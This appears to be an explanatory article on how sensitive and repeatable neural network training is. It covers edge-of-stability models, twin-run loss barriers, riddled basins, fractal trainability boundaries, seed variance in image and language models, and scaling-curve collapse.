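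Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, removed the second assumption by following the oscillation instead of averaging it away. Edge Flow consists of three linked equations. The centre moves according to the average of the gradients at the two ends of the swing, and the direction of the swing turns towards the sharpest direction. The size x of the swing changes according to

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

so it grows above the threshold and shrinks below it. (Time here runs in units in which one training step lasts η.) Nothing in these equations holds the sharpness at 2/η. It settles there because of the feedback, after an overshoot and a few diminishing waves that also appear in real runs and that the central flow leaves out. Edge Flow is cheaper to simulate as well, because it avoids the optimisation problem.

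Marion also found two ways to reduce loss spikes in the model, using simulations of a small network trained on 400 images. Moving the centre in finer steps suppressed the spike without disturbing the self-stabilisation. Starting with a larger oscillation also shrank the spike, because the feedback began sooner. At least in this model, the spike is therefore a side effect of taking long steps through a sharp turn. Marion gives no rigorous bound on the distance between Edge Flow and gradient descent, and tested Edge Flow only on small subsets of CIFAR-10.

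The coarse and detailed descriptions are consistent. *Rod Flow* (2026) introduced another detailed model, which treats two successive positions of the weights as the ends of a moving rod. Regis and Chewi showed that averaging this model over the rise and fall of the sharpness gives the central flow. In a network with two unstable directions, the rod lay along a single line at any moment, and that line kept turning. They compared the rod's oscillation with the central flow's prediction on a scale where 0 means identical and values near 1 mean very different. The mismatch was 0.69 for a single step and 0.06 after averaging over 250 steps. They also derived central flows for momentum methods, including the widely used optimiser Adam.

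### Limits of the theory

All these models describe full-batch training, in which every step uses the whole dataset. With mini-batches, the sharpness does not level off at a fixed value, though Cohen, Kaur and colleagues note that small batches and large steps keep it lower. Choosing examples at random also disturbs every step, and Cohen, Damian and colleagues say it is unclear whether any deterministic equation describes the average path of such a run. An equation might still predict the loss curve or the network's outputs even if none could predict the weights.

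Simulating the central flow also takes so much compute that Cohen, Damian and colleagues used only small networks and datasets. Nobody has run the flow on much larger ones, but the team expects it to hold there, since researchers have seen the edge of stability on much bigger image and translation datasets without noticeable differences.

Even on small networks, the central flow is less accurate after very large spikes, at higher learning rates, with the usual classification loss, and with ReLU, a common activation function that has a kink at zero. At very high learning rates, gradient descent sometimes diverges partway through training, which the central flow never does. Cohen, Damian and colleagues do not know whether a corrected flow could follow such runs or whether the runs are too chaotic for any flow. The strongest evidence for chaos, the exponential separation in the iris and digit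 networks, also appeared at high learning rates, where the theory is weakest.

There is also no general explanation of why the sharpness rises. Self-stabilisation explains what limits the sharpness but assumes that it rises. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that the rise is stronger with more training data, deeper networks and larger mini-batches. Proofs that the sharpness rises exist only for very simple models. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) cites one for two-layer linear networks, and *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that the sharpness rises past 2/η in one tiny classifier, for certain starting weights and learning rates.

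### What the average leaves open

Within these limits, the central flow shows that a training run can be erratic from step to step and still follow a predictable path on average. Unlike a climate projection, this prediction depends heavily on the starting point. The central flow averages over a few hundred consecutive steps of a single run, so different starting weights give a different path, which may end at a different solution.

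The tomato network is a simple case because, at a learning rate of 0.1, its sharpness is far below the threshold, so the central flow is plain gradient flow. This flow correctly predicts where both earlier example runs end, but the two trained networks give different answers for a ripe green tomato.

Changing the learning rate can also change the weights where training ends up. A higher rate lowers the limit on sharpness, which confines the run to a smaller region of weights. The central flow makes this effect explicit and predicts that a run will turn towards flatter regions. Because it treats the loss as a black box, it doesn't predict what a network in those regions has learned or how it will respond to off-distribution inputs.

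Averaging also doesn't remove the sensitivity to starting point near a ridge. On the loss with two valleys, at a low learning rate, runs that start just to either side of the hump end in different valleys without oscillating, so there are no oscillations to average out.

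## Training the same network twice with a tiny difference

On the loss with two valleys, a slight push changes the outcome only for runs that start very close to the hump. Nobody can draw the ridges and valleys of a real network's loss, which has thousands or billions of dimensions. But a researcher can train the same network twice, with one tiny change to the second run, and check whether both runs end in the same place.

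### How a twin run works

Altintas and colleagues train a network up to a chosen step, copy it, and slightly change the weights of one copy. Both copies then train to the end on the same mini-batches in the same order, with the same seeds and hardware settings that make the arithmetic repeat exactly. They confirmed that without the change, the two copies finish with identical weights. Any difference at the end therefore comes from the change and how training affected it.

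The distance between the two finished networks' weights is easy to calculate, but it can be large even when the networks don't differ in any important way. For example, if two units in a layer swap places along with their connections, many weights change but every output stays the same.

The main measure in this work is therefore the loss barrier. Take the final weights of the two networks, θ_A and θ_B, and calculate the loss L at points along the straight line between them. The barrier is the most by which the loss rises above what one would get by blending the losses at the two ends:

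barrier = max over α of [L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B)]

Here α runs from 0 to 1. On the two-valley loss, one run may end at w = 1 and the other at w = −1. Both endpoints have zero loss, but the line between them crosses the hump at w = 0, where the loss is 1/4, so the barrier is 1/4. The barrier between two runs that end in the same valley is about zero.

Two trained networks can have a zero barrier between them and still behave differently. On the line between the two trained tomato networks, at (0.55, 0.45) and (1.5, −0.5), the two weights always add up to 1, so the loss is always zero. But the two networks give different predictions for a ripe green tomato. Some experiments therefore also measure churn, the share of inputs on which two trained networks give different predictions.

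### Earlier versions of the experiment

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues introduced the barrier test in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They trained two copies of each network from the same starting weights, but with different mini-batches and different random distortions of the images. For every network except the smallest, the error rose to the level of random guessing when the weights were set partway between those of the two trained copies.

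They then let each network train for a while before copying it. Once ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, had completed 2,000 of its 63,000 training steps on CIFAR-10, its copies ended in the same valley even when they saw the data in different orders. ResNet-50, a larger network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, had to complete about 20 per cent of its training before its copies did the same. Copies made later have less time to drift apart, which could explain the result by itself. To test this, Frankle and colleagues trained late copies of two networks for a full-length run after copying, and the barriers hardly changed.

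Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, found that which valley the network would end up in was determined within two or three epochs (complete passes through the training data). They called the period before that chaotic. They did not measure a Lyapunov exponent, so the word described how fast the network was changing and how much the outcome still depended on the data order.

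The copies in both experiments saw different data at every step, so we can't use their results to separate the growth of tiny differences from the steady addition of new ones. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, avoided this problem by fixing every source of randomness and changing one weight in the first layer by a single bit. This is the smallest change that 32-bit arithmetic allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

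After one epoch on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the two networks differed by 0.18 percentage points. After two it differed by 2.33 points, and after three by 10.42. By the end of training their accuracies were almost equal, at 90.0 and 90.12 per cent, but the networks still made different predictions. Across 100 runs that each began with a different one-bit change, the average pair disagreed on 10.6 per cent of the test images, compared with 10.7 per cent when all the random choices differed.

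Summers and Dinneen repeated the test on a network with no hidden layer, which has a bowl-shaped loss. A one-bit change altered none of its test predictions. Adding just one hidden layer made the results vary from run to run.

### One weight at the start

Altintas and colleagues fixed the randomness, as in the one-bit test, and copied the network at different times during training. Their main network was a wider ResNet-20, trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. Changing one of its roughly one million weights at the start of training reliably led to a barrier between the twins. The change was smaller than the rounding differences that graphics processors introduce in ordinary use.

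The sensitivity fell quickly. Barriers were already much lower when the team made the same changes 0.5 per cent of the way through training, after about 125 steps. Halfway through, only changes of about 10 per cent of the size of the starting weights still produced a barrier. The network therefore left the sensitive region early and moved into a valley that took larger and larger changes to escape.

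The barriers could have appeared even if the twins had learned the same function, because their units might have been in a different order. To test this, the team used an efficient algorithm to match one twin's units to the other's as closely as it could, but this did not lower the barriers. A better algorithm might lower them. However, the twins' internal responses to the same images also differed more when the barrier was higher, so the twins seem to differ at least partly in what they compute.

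*New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* describes a separate twin test with identical mini-batches and a change of size 10⁻⁷. For VGG-16, another image classifier, only changes in the first 2,500 steps led to a large barrier later, and churn followed the same pattern. For ResNet-20, the turning point came between steps 100 and 500. The timing depends on the network and the test, but the turning point came early in training in each of these experiments.

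One result from Summers and Dinneen seems to contradict this. They trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs and only then let the data order or another random choice vary. The final accuracies varied almost as much as when the randomness began at the start, and the spread shrank only gradually as they delayed the randomness further.

The two findings may be compatible. In the delayed test, the networks received new disturbances at every remaining step, whereas Altintas and colleagues disturbed theirs once. The findings also use different measures, and networks in the same valley can still give different answers. The first steps of training may determine which valley a network enters, and later noise may determine where in that valley it stops and therefore which borderline images it gets wrong.

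### Whether the gap grows exponentially

Chaos would make the gap between twins grow exponentially. Altintas and colleagues measured both the distance between the twins' weights and the barrier throughout training, and neither grew exponentially. The size of the initial change also made almost no difference to the curves, whereas under steady exponential growth, a change 100 times larger would produce a gap 100 times larger at every later step until the gap reached its limit.

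This is good evidence against describing the whole run as chaotic. It does not rule out a short burst of exponential growth at the start, like the one of about 30 steps in the handwritten-digit network. Such a burst could bring every change up to the same size before the slower growth over the rest of a 25,000-step run, which would explain why the curves look alike. Altintas and colleagues do not establish the mechanism.

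Twins can also end up in the same valley when their weights are far apart. In one fine-tuning test, the team first trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, then continued on CIFAR-10 with one copy disturbed. A change of relative size 0.00001 grew until the twins were 39.4 units apart, and a change 1,000 times larger left them 40.4 units apart. The barrier was zero in both cases, which means the twins were still in the same valley.

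### Fine-tuning after longer pre-training

The image results suggest that more training makes a network more stable. If this also held for language models, a heavily pre-trained model would turn out much the same each time a developer fine-tuned it.

Altintas and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning copies of MultiBERT, a language model, on five language tasks. The copies came from steps 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 of its pre-training. In two of the tasks, both about whether one text supports another, the copy with the longest pre-training had the highest barriers. They saw the same tendency when they fine-tuned OLMo, a model with about a billion weights, on mathematical word problems. Among image models, one transformer that had received an extra round of training had barriers ten times as high as a version of the same size without it.

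They suggest that long pre-training may fit a model so closely to its original data that it becomes brittle. As evidence, they note that the most heavily trained MultiBERT copy scored worst on the two tasks before fine-tuning. But all the copies scored close to 50 per cent then, about what guessing would achieve, so the comparison is weak evidence. Although this copy was the least repeatable starting point, it was the most accurate on both tasks after fine-tuning, scoring 91 per cent on one of them against 89 and 84 for the others.

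The fine-tuning figures average only two runs each, so they are better evidence that the simple rule fails than of what should replace it.

### Riddled basins

Twin runs show that a tiny change can matter, but they don't show how the basins of attraction are arranged. If the borders between basins were smooth, most starting points would lie inside one basin, and a small enough change would not move them out of it. Ly and Gong, physicists at the University of Sydney, propose that the basins are riddled instead. A basin is riddled if every neighbourhood of every point in it, however small, contains a positive volume of starting points that lead somewhere else.

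The two-valley loss has no riddled basins at a low learning rate. In a riddled basin, an arbitrarily small push from any starting point can change where the run ends up. With the two-valley loss at η = 0.5, a run that starts at w = 0.5 still reaches the minimum at 1 after any push smaller than 0.5.

Ly and Gong show how riddling can arise in a network with four weights. It has one input x, two hidden units and one output:

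f(x) = ½[v₁ tanh(√2 u₁x) + v₂ tanh(√2 u₂x)]

The weights u₁ and u₂ lead into the hidden units, v₁ and v₂ lead out of them, and tanh is a smooth S-shaped function. Gradient descent trains the network on eight random data points, using all eight at each step.

The first ingredient is symmetry. If the two units have the same weights, they receive the same gradient at every step and stay identical. These settings form a plane in the four-dimensional space of weights, and a run that starts on it never leaves. A second plane contains the settings in which one unit's weights are the negatives of the other's.

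The second ingredient is chaos within the first plane. At a learning rate of 2.7, the motion there never settles, and its Lyapunov exponent is about 0.119. Runs that start near the plane are usually drawn towards it, but only weakly. The exponent for the distance from the plane is −0.019, so the distance shrinks by about 2 per cent per step on average.

That weak average hides stretches in which the distance grows, and these stretches are the third ingredient. Ly and Gong cut a long run into pieces of 32 steps and found growth in 28.9 per cent of them, compared with 0.7 per cent for pieces of 512 steps. A run approaching the plane can therefore enter a stretch of growth and move away again.

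Finally, the run must be able to end up elsewhere, which here means on the second plane or at infinity. The chaotic motion passes close to every part of the attractor, so starting points that later meet a bad stretch lie everywhere around it and leave holes in the basin at every scale.

The planes follow exactly from the equations, but the other evidence comes from simulation. Ly and Gong infer the unstable points on the attractor from the bad stretches instead of locating them. The result also depends heavily on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1 they found no riddling, and at 1 they found only a mixture of riddled and ordinary regions. As with the cubic map, the loss was the same in every case.

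### The uncertainty exponent

To measure how finely the basins are mixed, one can start many pairs of runs a distance of at most ε apart and count the fraction f(ε) that end in different places. Near a fractal border, this fraction usually follows a power law:

f(ε) ∝ ε^φ

The power φ is the uncertainty exponent. When the border is smooth, φ is 1, so specifying the starting weights twice as precisely halves the risk of a different outcome. In the four-weight model, φ is 0.08, so halving the risk requires dividing ε by 2^(1/0.08), or about 5,800. Cutting it to a tenth requires dividing ε by about 3 trillion.

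The uncertainty exponent concerns where runs end, whereas a Lyapunov exponent measures how fast they separate.

With φ at 0.08, the risk in a riddled basin approaches zero as ε does, but so slowly that computers run out of digits long before the risk becomes small. Ly and Gong sometimes say that no increase in precision can remove the risk, which is true in practice but not strictly.

### Half a million networks

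Ly and Gong then trained about 500,000 networks to look for the same pattern in deeper models. These included several image classifiers and the language model BERT, trained with various methods. Their main example is a 12-layer image classifier that they reduced to 12,036 weights and trained on MNIST digits with half of the training labels deliberately wrong.

They used wrong labels because these make the task harder and make some units die off sooner, which shortens the experiment. A unit dies off when all the weights into and out of it shrink to almost zero. They defined the outcome of a run as the set of units that died, and counted 1,772 different outcomes on a 255 by 255 grid of starting points.

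They then took one starting point and trained many networks from slightly different positions around it. About 48 per cent of pairs ended with different sets of dead units. Moving the starting points ten orders of magnitude closer together did not measurably change this share, and the fitted exponent was 0.000 ± 0.002. Flipping the last bit of one weight also gave 48 per cent.

Two networks can have different dead units and still give the same answers, so Ly and Gong also measured churn. It levelled off at about 2.9 per cent and, like the difference in dead units, did not shrink with greater precision. They got consistent results from 32 measures of how similar two networks are.

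This setting is far from ordinary practice, because the network is tiny and developers do not normally train on data with half the labels wrong. The starting point also came from a region where the map of outcomes was visibly mixed, though Ly and Gong report similar results elsewhere. The effect also appeared with correct labels, where churn averaged 3.5 per cent and barely changed over six orders of magnitude of distance. At the smallest distances it dropped suddenly to zero, which Ly and Gong attribute to the limits of computer arithmetic.

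Riddling predicts a flat curve, but other mechanisms could also produce one. For example, training might amplify every small difference early on and then settle into one of many ordinary valleys. The tested differences span ten orders of magnitude, which is only about 33 doublings, and the main example trained for roughly 14,000 steps. Any difference in that range could therefore grow to full size before the outcome was decided, and the curve would be flat even without riddled basins. An experimenter could distinguish the explanations by using arithmetic with many more digits and looking for a distance below which the twins always agree. Ly and Gong present riddling in deep networks as a candidate explanation that fits the evidence.

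### A fractal border that leaves safe regions

Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, also found fractals, but he kept the starting weights fixed and varied the learning rates. He used a network with 272 weights, gave each of its two layers its own learning rate, and recorded whether training converged or diverged for millions of combinations of the two rates. He then zoomed in on the border between convergence and divergence about 50 times, doubling the magnification each time.

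New detail kept appearing over more than ten orders of magnitude in all six versions of the experiment, including one with mini-batches and one with a single training example. Other work suggests that simple conditions are enough to produce the effect. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) produces such borders by adding a cosine ripple to a simple loss. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) also describes fractal-like borders in small versions of the kind of transformer used for language models.

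The fractal dimension measures how rough such a border is. A smooth curve has dimension 1, and a curve crumpled enough to fill an area has dimension 2. The borders Sohl-Dickstein measured had dimensions from 1.17 to 1.98. A standard formula gives the uncertainty exponent in a plane as 2 minus the border's dimension, so these dimensions correspond to exponents from 0.83 down to 0.02. Near the roughest border, predicting whether training will succeed is about as hard as predicting the outcome in a riddled basin.

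Fractal boundaries and riddled basins differ in how much of the space they affect. Sohl-Dickstein saw fractal structure only at the border between successful and failed training. A developer can avoid it by choosing learning rates far enough from the border that all nearby choices also train successfully. A riddled basin has no such safe region, and the competing outcomes can all be successful networks. Choosing learning rates away from the trainability border may still mean giving up the best ones, since Sohl-Dickstein notes that these typically lie near the edge of instability.

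### Where the twin experiments agree and clash

Altintas et al. and Ly and Gong both find that a change near the limit of computer precision, made at the start of training, is enough to alter the outcome, and that making the change smaller does little to reduce its effect. Both teams also find that the two networks can differ in what they compute as well as in their weights.

They differ on what happens later in training. In a riddled basin, holes exist arbitrarily close to the attractor, so sensitivity should decline during training but never vanish. Ly and Gong cite the delayed-noise result of Summers and Dinneen in support. The barriers that Altintas and colleagues measured suggest a valley with solid walls, since no small change in the second half of training moved a network out of its valley. Their test would miss holes that had become very rare, as well as changes in the network's answers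 that produced no barrier.

The results on BERT are harder to reconcile. Altintas and colleagues found that larger changes during fine-tuning led to higher barriers, and that the size of the change affected barriers more in BERT than in their image classifiers. Ly and Gong fine-tuned BERT to judge whether film reviews were favourable and found that churn stayed at 27 per cent as the size of the change varied over ten orders of magnitude. The two studies used different tasks, starting points and measures. Measuring both barriers and churn on the same twins would show whether the disagreement is real.

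Part of the 27 per cent churn may come from fine-tuning runs that went badly. Each review has only two possible labels, so whenever two networks disagree, one of them is wrong. The networks' average error must therefore be at least 13.5 per cent.

### How much 2.9 per cent matters

Churn of 2.9 per cent means that the twins disagree on about 290 of every 10,000 digits. Two networks can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Networks in this experiment averaged 97.6 per cent accuracy, or 240 mistakes per 10,000 digits, so the twins could have disagreed on at most 480.

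Fort and colleagues accounted for this by dividing churn by the amount expected if two networks with the same error rates made their mistakes independently. A score of 0 means the networks make identical predictions, and 1 means that knowing one network's mistakes doesn't help predict the other's. The scores below come from applying their formula to the published accuracy and churn.

| Twin runs | Accuracy | Churn | Score |
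|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, correct labels (Summers and Dinneen) | 99.1% | 0.30% | 0.18 |
| Digits, half the labels wrong (Ly and Gong) | 97.6% | 2.9% | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (Summers and Dinneen) | 90.0% | 10.6% | 0.56 |
| ImageNet photographs (Summers and Dinneen) | 71.9% | 20.6% | 0.43 |

By this measure, 2.9 per cent is not small. The twin networks give the same answer for nearly every easy digit, but they agree on the hard ones much less than one might expect. The first two rows also show that churn is not fixed by the task, since the same digits give very different scores when the network and labels change.

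In the CIFAR-10 runs, accuracy after a one-bit change varied with a standard deviation of only 0.21 percentage points, which matters little to a developer who cares about average performance. The objective determined the network's accuracy within a narrow range, but it did not determine which images the network classified correctly. If networks trained this way disagree about a medical scan, the patient's diagnosis may depend on a rounding error in training.

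### Reproducibility and performance

Lower learning rates make twins more alike. When Ly and Gong reduced the rate for BERT from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷, churn fell from 27 to 0.1 per cent, but the network learned less well. They found a similar trade-off in most of the settings they tested, but not in the digit network with correct labels.

Part of this trade-off may be trivial. With a learning rate 500 times lower and the same number of steps, the weights hardly move, so the twin networks stay similar. A fairer test would give the slow runs enough extra steps to reach the same accuracy as the fast ones.

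There is also evidence that the two aims can go together. Altintas and colleagues made their image classifier more stable by raising the learning rate more gradually at the start, and its accuracy stayed at 89 per cent. A wider network with fewer layers was more stable still, at the same accuracy. Combining the two helped further but did not remove the barriers at the start. (On the effect of larger mini-batches, the main text and the appendix of their paper give opposite accounts.)

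Another method averages the predictions of several networks without making training itself more stable. Summers and Dinneen combined the predictions of 20 separately trained networks, and churn between such groups fell from 10.7 to 2.0 per cent. Averaging usually raises accuracy as well, by 1.8 points for a group of two. Training 20 networks takes 20 times as much computation, so they also tried combining five snapshots from a single training run and several shifted and mirrored copies of each image. This reduced churn to 4.6 per cent and needed extra computation only when the networks were in use.

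### Large models and learned goals

The largest network in these experiments that trained from random weights was an image classifier. OLMo has about a billion weights, but Altintas and colleagues disturbed it only during fine-tuning. Ly and Gong write that a full test of riddling needs tens of thousands of training runs, which rules out the largest models. Even one twin run doubles the compute needed for pre-training. Small networks could overstate or understate how sensitive large ones are, since wide networks were more stable but long pre-training sometimes made language models less stable.

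These tests are also limited in what they measure. A barrier describes the loss along a path between two networks, and churn counts disagreements on images or reviews much like those in the training data. Neither measures how the twins would behave on inputs unlike that data. Two language models could choose different words in a fifth of their sentences and still pursue the same aim. They could also agree on every test question but behave differently in a situation that training never covered.

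Agreement between twins would not prove that the objective had determined the result either. Two copies of the tomato network that start 10⁻⁸ apart finish with a zero barrier between them and agree on every tomato because they started in almost the same place, but both misjudge a ripe green one.

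## What repeats from one training run to the next

A one-bit change to a CIFAR-10 network changed its predictions on about one in ten test images, but accuracy varied by only about 0.2 percentage points across such networks. The actual differences in quality between the networks are even smaller.

### Lucky seeds

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained the same nine-layer image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. The networks averaged 94.42 per cent accuracy on the 10,000 test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points. The highest accuracy was above 95 per cent, so a developer might be tempted to train many times and keep the best network.

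To find out whether the highest-scoring networks were better than the others, Jordan split the test photographs in half. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, so their higher scores had come from luck with particular photographs.

We therefore need to distinguish the score on one test set from true accuracy, the share of photographs a network would get right in an unlimited supply of the same kind. Nobody can measure true accuracy directly, but Jordan found a way to estimate how much it varies between runs. Suppose a network's mistakes are independent, so that an error on one photograph doesn't change the chance of an error on another. The test score is then the average of 10,000 separate coin flips, each with its own bias, and its standard deviation should be 0.145 points.

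The measured figure of 0.149 is slightly higher. The excess comes from differences that affect many photographs at once, as a real difference in quality would. Variances add, so the standard deviation of true accuracy is about √(0.149² − 0.145²), or 0.034 points. Jordan's more exact figure is 0.033. For 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation was 0.118 points for test scores and 0.034 points for true accuracy.

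The assumption that a network's errors on different photographs are independent was nearly correct. For example, 36.2 per cent of the CIFAR-10 networks recognised one difficult photograph and 60.7 per cent recognised another. If the errors were independent, 21.97 per cent would have recognised both, and 21.83 per cent did. The actual and expected percentages differed by 2 points or more for only five of the nearly 50 million pairs of photographs.

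### Why test scores vary when quality does not

Networks trained with different seeds tend to be calibrated as a group. Among the photographs that 30 per cent of them label "cat", about 30 per cent are cats. Jordan proved that this property makes some variation in test scores unavoidable.

The argument is simplest with two classes. Suppose that a share q of all runs label an input positive. Calibration means that such inputs really are positive with probability q. A run chosen at random can be wrong by labelling a negative input positive, which has probability (1 − q)q, or by labelling a positive one negative, which has probability q(1 − q). Its chance of error is therefore 2q(1 − q). Whether a run gets the input right is a coin flip with variance q(1 − q), exactly half the chance of error. Averaging over n inputs with independent errors divides the variance by n:

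variance of the test score ≈ error rate / 2n

With an error rate of 10 per cent and 10,000 test inputs, the standard deviation is 0.22 percentage points. With a million inputs, it would be 0.022. Jordan tested the formula on 511 ways of sorting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and it predicted the spread of scores almost perfectly (R² = 0.996).

If every run in a calibrated group gives an input the same label, calibration implies that the label is correct. So the runs must disagree wherever they make errors.

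True accuracy stays steady from run to run because errors are nearly independent across many thousands of inputs, so good and bad luck cancel out. Calibration does not guarantee this steadiness, since the full formula has a separate term for variation in true accuracy, which calibration does not limit.

This explains how training can be both sensitive and repeatable. Jordan also repeated Summers and Dinneen's twin test with a larger change to one weight, and confirmed that twins end up disagreeing almost as often as networks trained with different seeds.

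### When true accuracy does vary

Training has to run long enough for true accuracy to become consistent between runs. After four epochs, its standard deviation across runs was 0.52 points. A learning rate of 0.5 gave the best average accuracy, and doubling it raised the variance of true accuracy fivefold. Jordan conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the largest one that does not cause significant variation in true accuracy between runs.

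Fine-tuning can also be unstable. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Across runs, true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, so the random seed made a real difference to the larger model's quality.

The ImageNet classifiers varied more in accuracy on inputs unlike their training data. On a collection of sketches, the standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.257 points, more than seven times the figure for ordinary photographs. With that much variation, a group of 50 runs will usually include two whose accuracy on sketches differs by over a point. Jordan does not explain why, but the result limits the main finding, because networks that are equally good on familiar inputs may not be equally good on unfamiliar ones.

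### Fifty language models

Language models cost far more to train, so few researchers have trained the same one many times. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs to Pythia, a family of language models built for research. There were nine new runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, which makes ten per size with the originals. Each seed changed both the starting weights and how the text was shuffled into batches. Every run took 143,000 steps and covered about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

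Within each model size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, and so was the information inside the models. The team trained simple classifiers to read properties such as part of speech and sentiment from each model's internal activity. These classifiers improved at similar points in training across seeds, and their performance curves were also closely correlated across model sizes.

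The models agreed much less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, perhaps because the models gave the same wrong answers at first, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. On a test with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer on only 62.5 per cent of questions.

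In two of the ten largest models, seeds 3 and 4, the loss spiked and test scores dropped suddenly. To compare them with the others, the team calculated statistics of the weights throughout training, such as their average size and spread, and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. The stable runs went through the states in order. The two outliers entered one state too early, skipped the next and later returned to an earlier one.

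The failed runs left the usual sequence long before their test scores fell, which suggests that the weights could be used to detect failure early. But the team needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final performance reliably. Only two of the ten runs failed, so there is also little data on what a failure looks like.

The timing of transitions between states varied most between runs in the largest models. Among models with 160 million weights, each transition came at nearly the same step in every run, with a standard deviation of at most 1,600 steps. At 410 million weights, the standard deviation was over 20,000 steps for the first three transitions, even without the two outliers. Five model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to assume that larger models are more regular in every respect.

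### Seeds that part and meet again

A multiple-choice answer hides how confident a model was. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full list of probabilities that each model gave for the next token. They used five of the ten Pythia seeds at each size and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(s) log [p(s)/p′(s)]

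where p(s) and p′(s) are the probabilities that two models give to token s. D is zero when the models agree exactly. If only two tokens are possible, and one model gives them 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gives 0.6 and 0.4, D is about 0.23.

The difference between models trained from different seeds went through four phases. Until about step 16 it hardly changed, and every model treated all tokens as roughly equally likely. Between steps 16 and 256 the models became much more alike as they learned how common each token is and ignored the context. From step 256 to about step 2,000 they became much less alike as they began to use context. They then slowly became more alike again, starting at about the time they formed induction heads, which are components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it.

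The loss fell throughout, even while models trained from different seeds grew less alike. Each model's predictions came closer to real text, but in a different way.

Runs of larger models were faster to converge again. Runs of the smallest models hardly converged again, and finished about as far apart as they had started. One of the five runs at 410 million weights, seed 3, was an outlier, which if anything should have made the largest models look less alike.

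By the end of training, models trained from different seeds had come to agree on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens they ended farther apart than they started, even though the loss on those tokens also fell. Fehlauer and colleagues used only 4,662 tokens of English text, and they caution that the learning rate was still rising during the early phases, which may have affected their timing.

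### Loss curves with one shape

The most precise regularities concern the loss itself. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. A common form is

L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

Here t is the number of tokens processed, p is the number of weights, and L₀ is the estimated loss that no amount of training removes. Choosing suitable units removes the other constants. If ν is 0.5, quadrupling the number of weights halves the third term. Developers fit such formulas to small models and use them to predict a large model's loss before training it.

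In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that the regularity extends to the whole loss curve. They trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million weights to predict the next token in records of chess games and in small computer-generated images. They trained each model for about the length of time that made the best use of its computing budget. For each model, they subtracted L₀ from the loss, divided the result by its value at the end of training, and plotted it against the fraction of training completed. The curves for all sizes matched almost exactly.

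The scaling law explains why. Using a computing budget well means balancing the two shrinking terms, since more data helps little when the model is too small, and more weights help little when data is short. At the best balance, the data term is always r = ν/μ times the size term. After a fraction x of training, the rescaled loss is then

(r x^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1)

The formula no longer contains the number of weights. If μ and ν are both 0.5, for example, every model's reducible loss a quarter of the way through training is 1.5 times its final value. This derivation assumes the scaling law, so it doesn't explain why losses follow power laws.

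When the learning rate decayed to zero, the match became closer. For up to the last half of training, the normalized curves of models of different sizes differed by less than the original curves of a single size varied between seeds. Qiu and colleagues call this supercollapse. It happens because a run whose loss is slightly high late in training usually ends with a slightly high loss too, so dividing the curve by its own final loss cancels most of the variation between seeds. The final loss itself still varies with the seed, and supercollapse does not make it easier to predict.

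*Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the finding to language models with up to 3.9 billion weights. The curves matched only if the models had the same learning-rate schedule, the same ratio of training tokens to weights, and the same value for a setting that controls how far back the optimiser averages its updates. Meta's Llama-2 models did not share these, and their curves do not match. The common shape therefore depends on these training choices as well as on how networks learn.

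The team used the loss curve of a smaller model to find out when a run with 1.8 billion weights had gone wrong. The loss visibly rose only after 90 per cent of training, but by comparing the two curves they found that the trouble had begun at about 60 per cent, just when the job had restarted on a different allocation of computers. The cause was a numerical fault in the code that calculated the loss. After they fixed it and restarted from before that point, the run followed the expected curve. They could also predict the final loss of a training run well enough to pick nearly the best setting after 10 to 30 per cent of training.

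The central flow predicts a run's smoothed loss curve from that run's own weights. Curve collapse gives only the loss, but it doesn't require the weights, and it carries over from small models to large ones.

### Stages that recur in order

Networks also learn some things in a repeatable order. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) tracks a language model with about 3 million weights during training. The model first learned which token tends to follow which, then common phrases of several tokens. Next it formed attention heads that attend to the previous token, and then induction heads.

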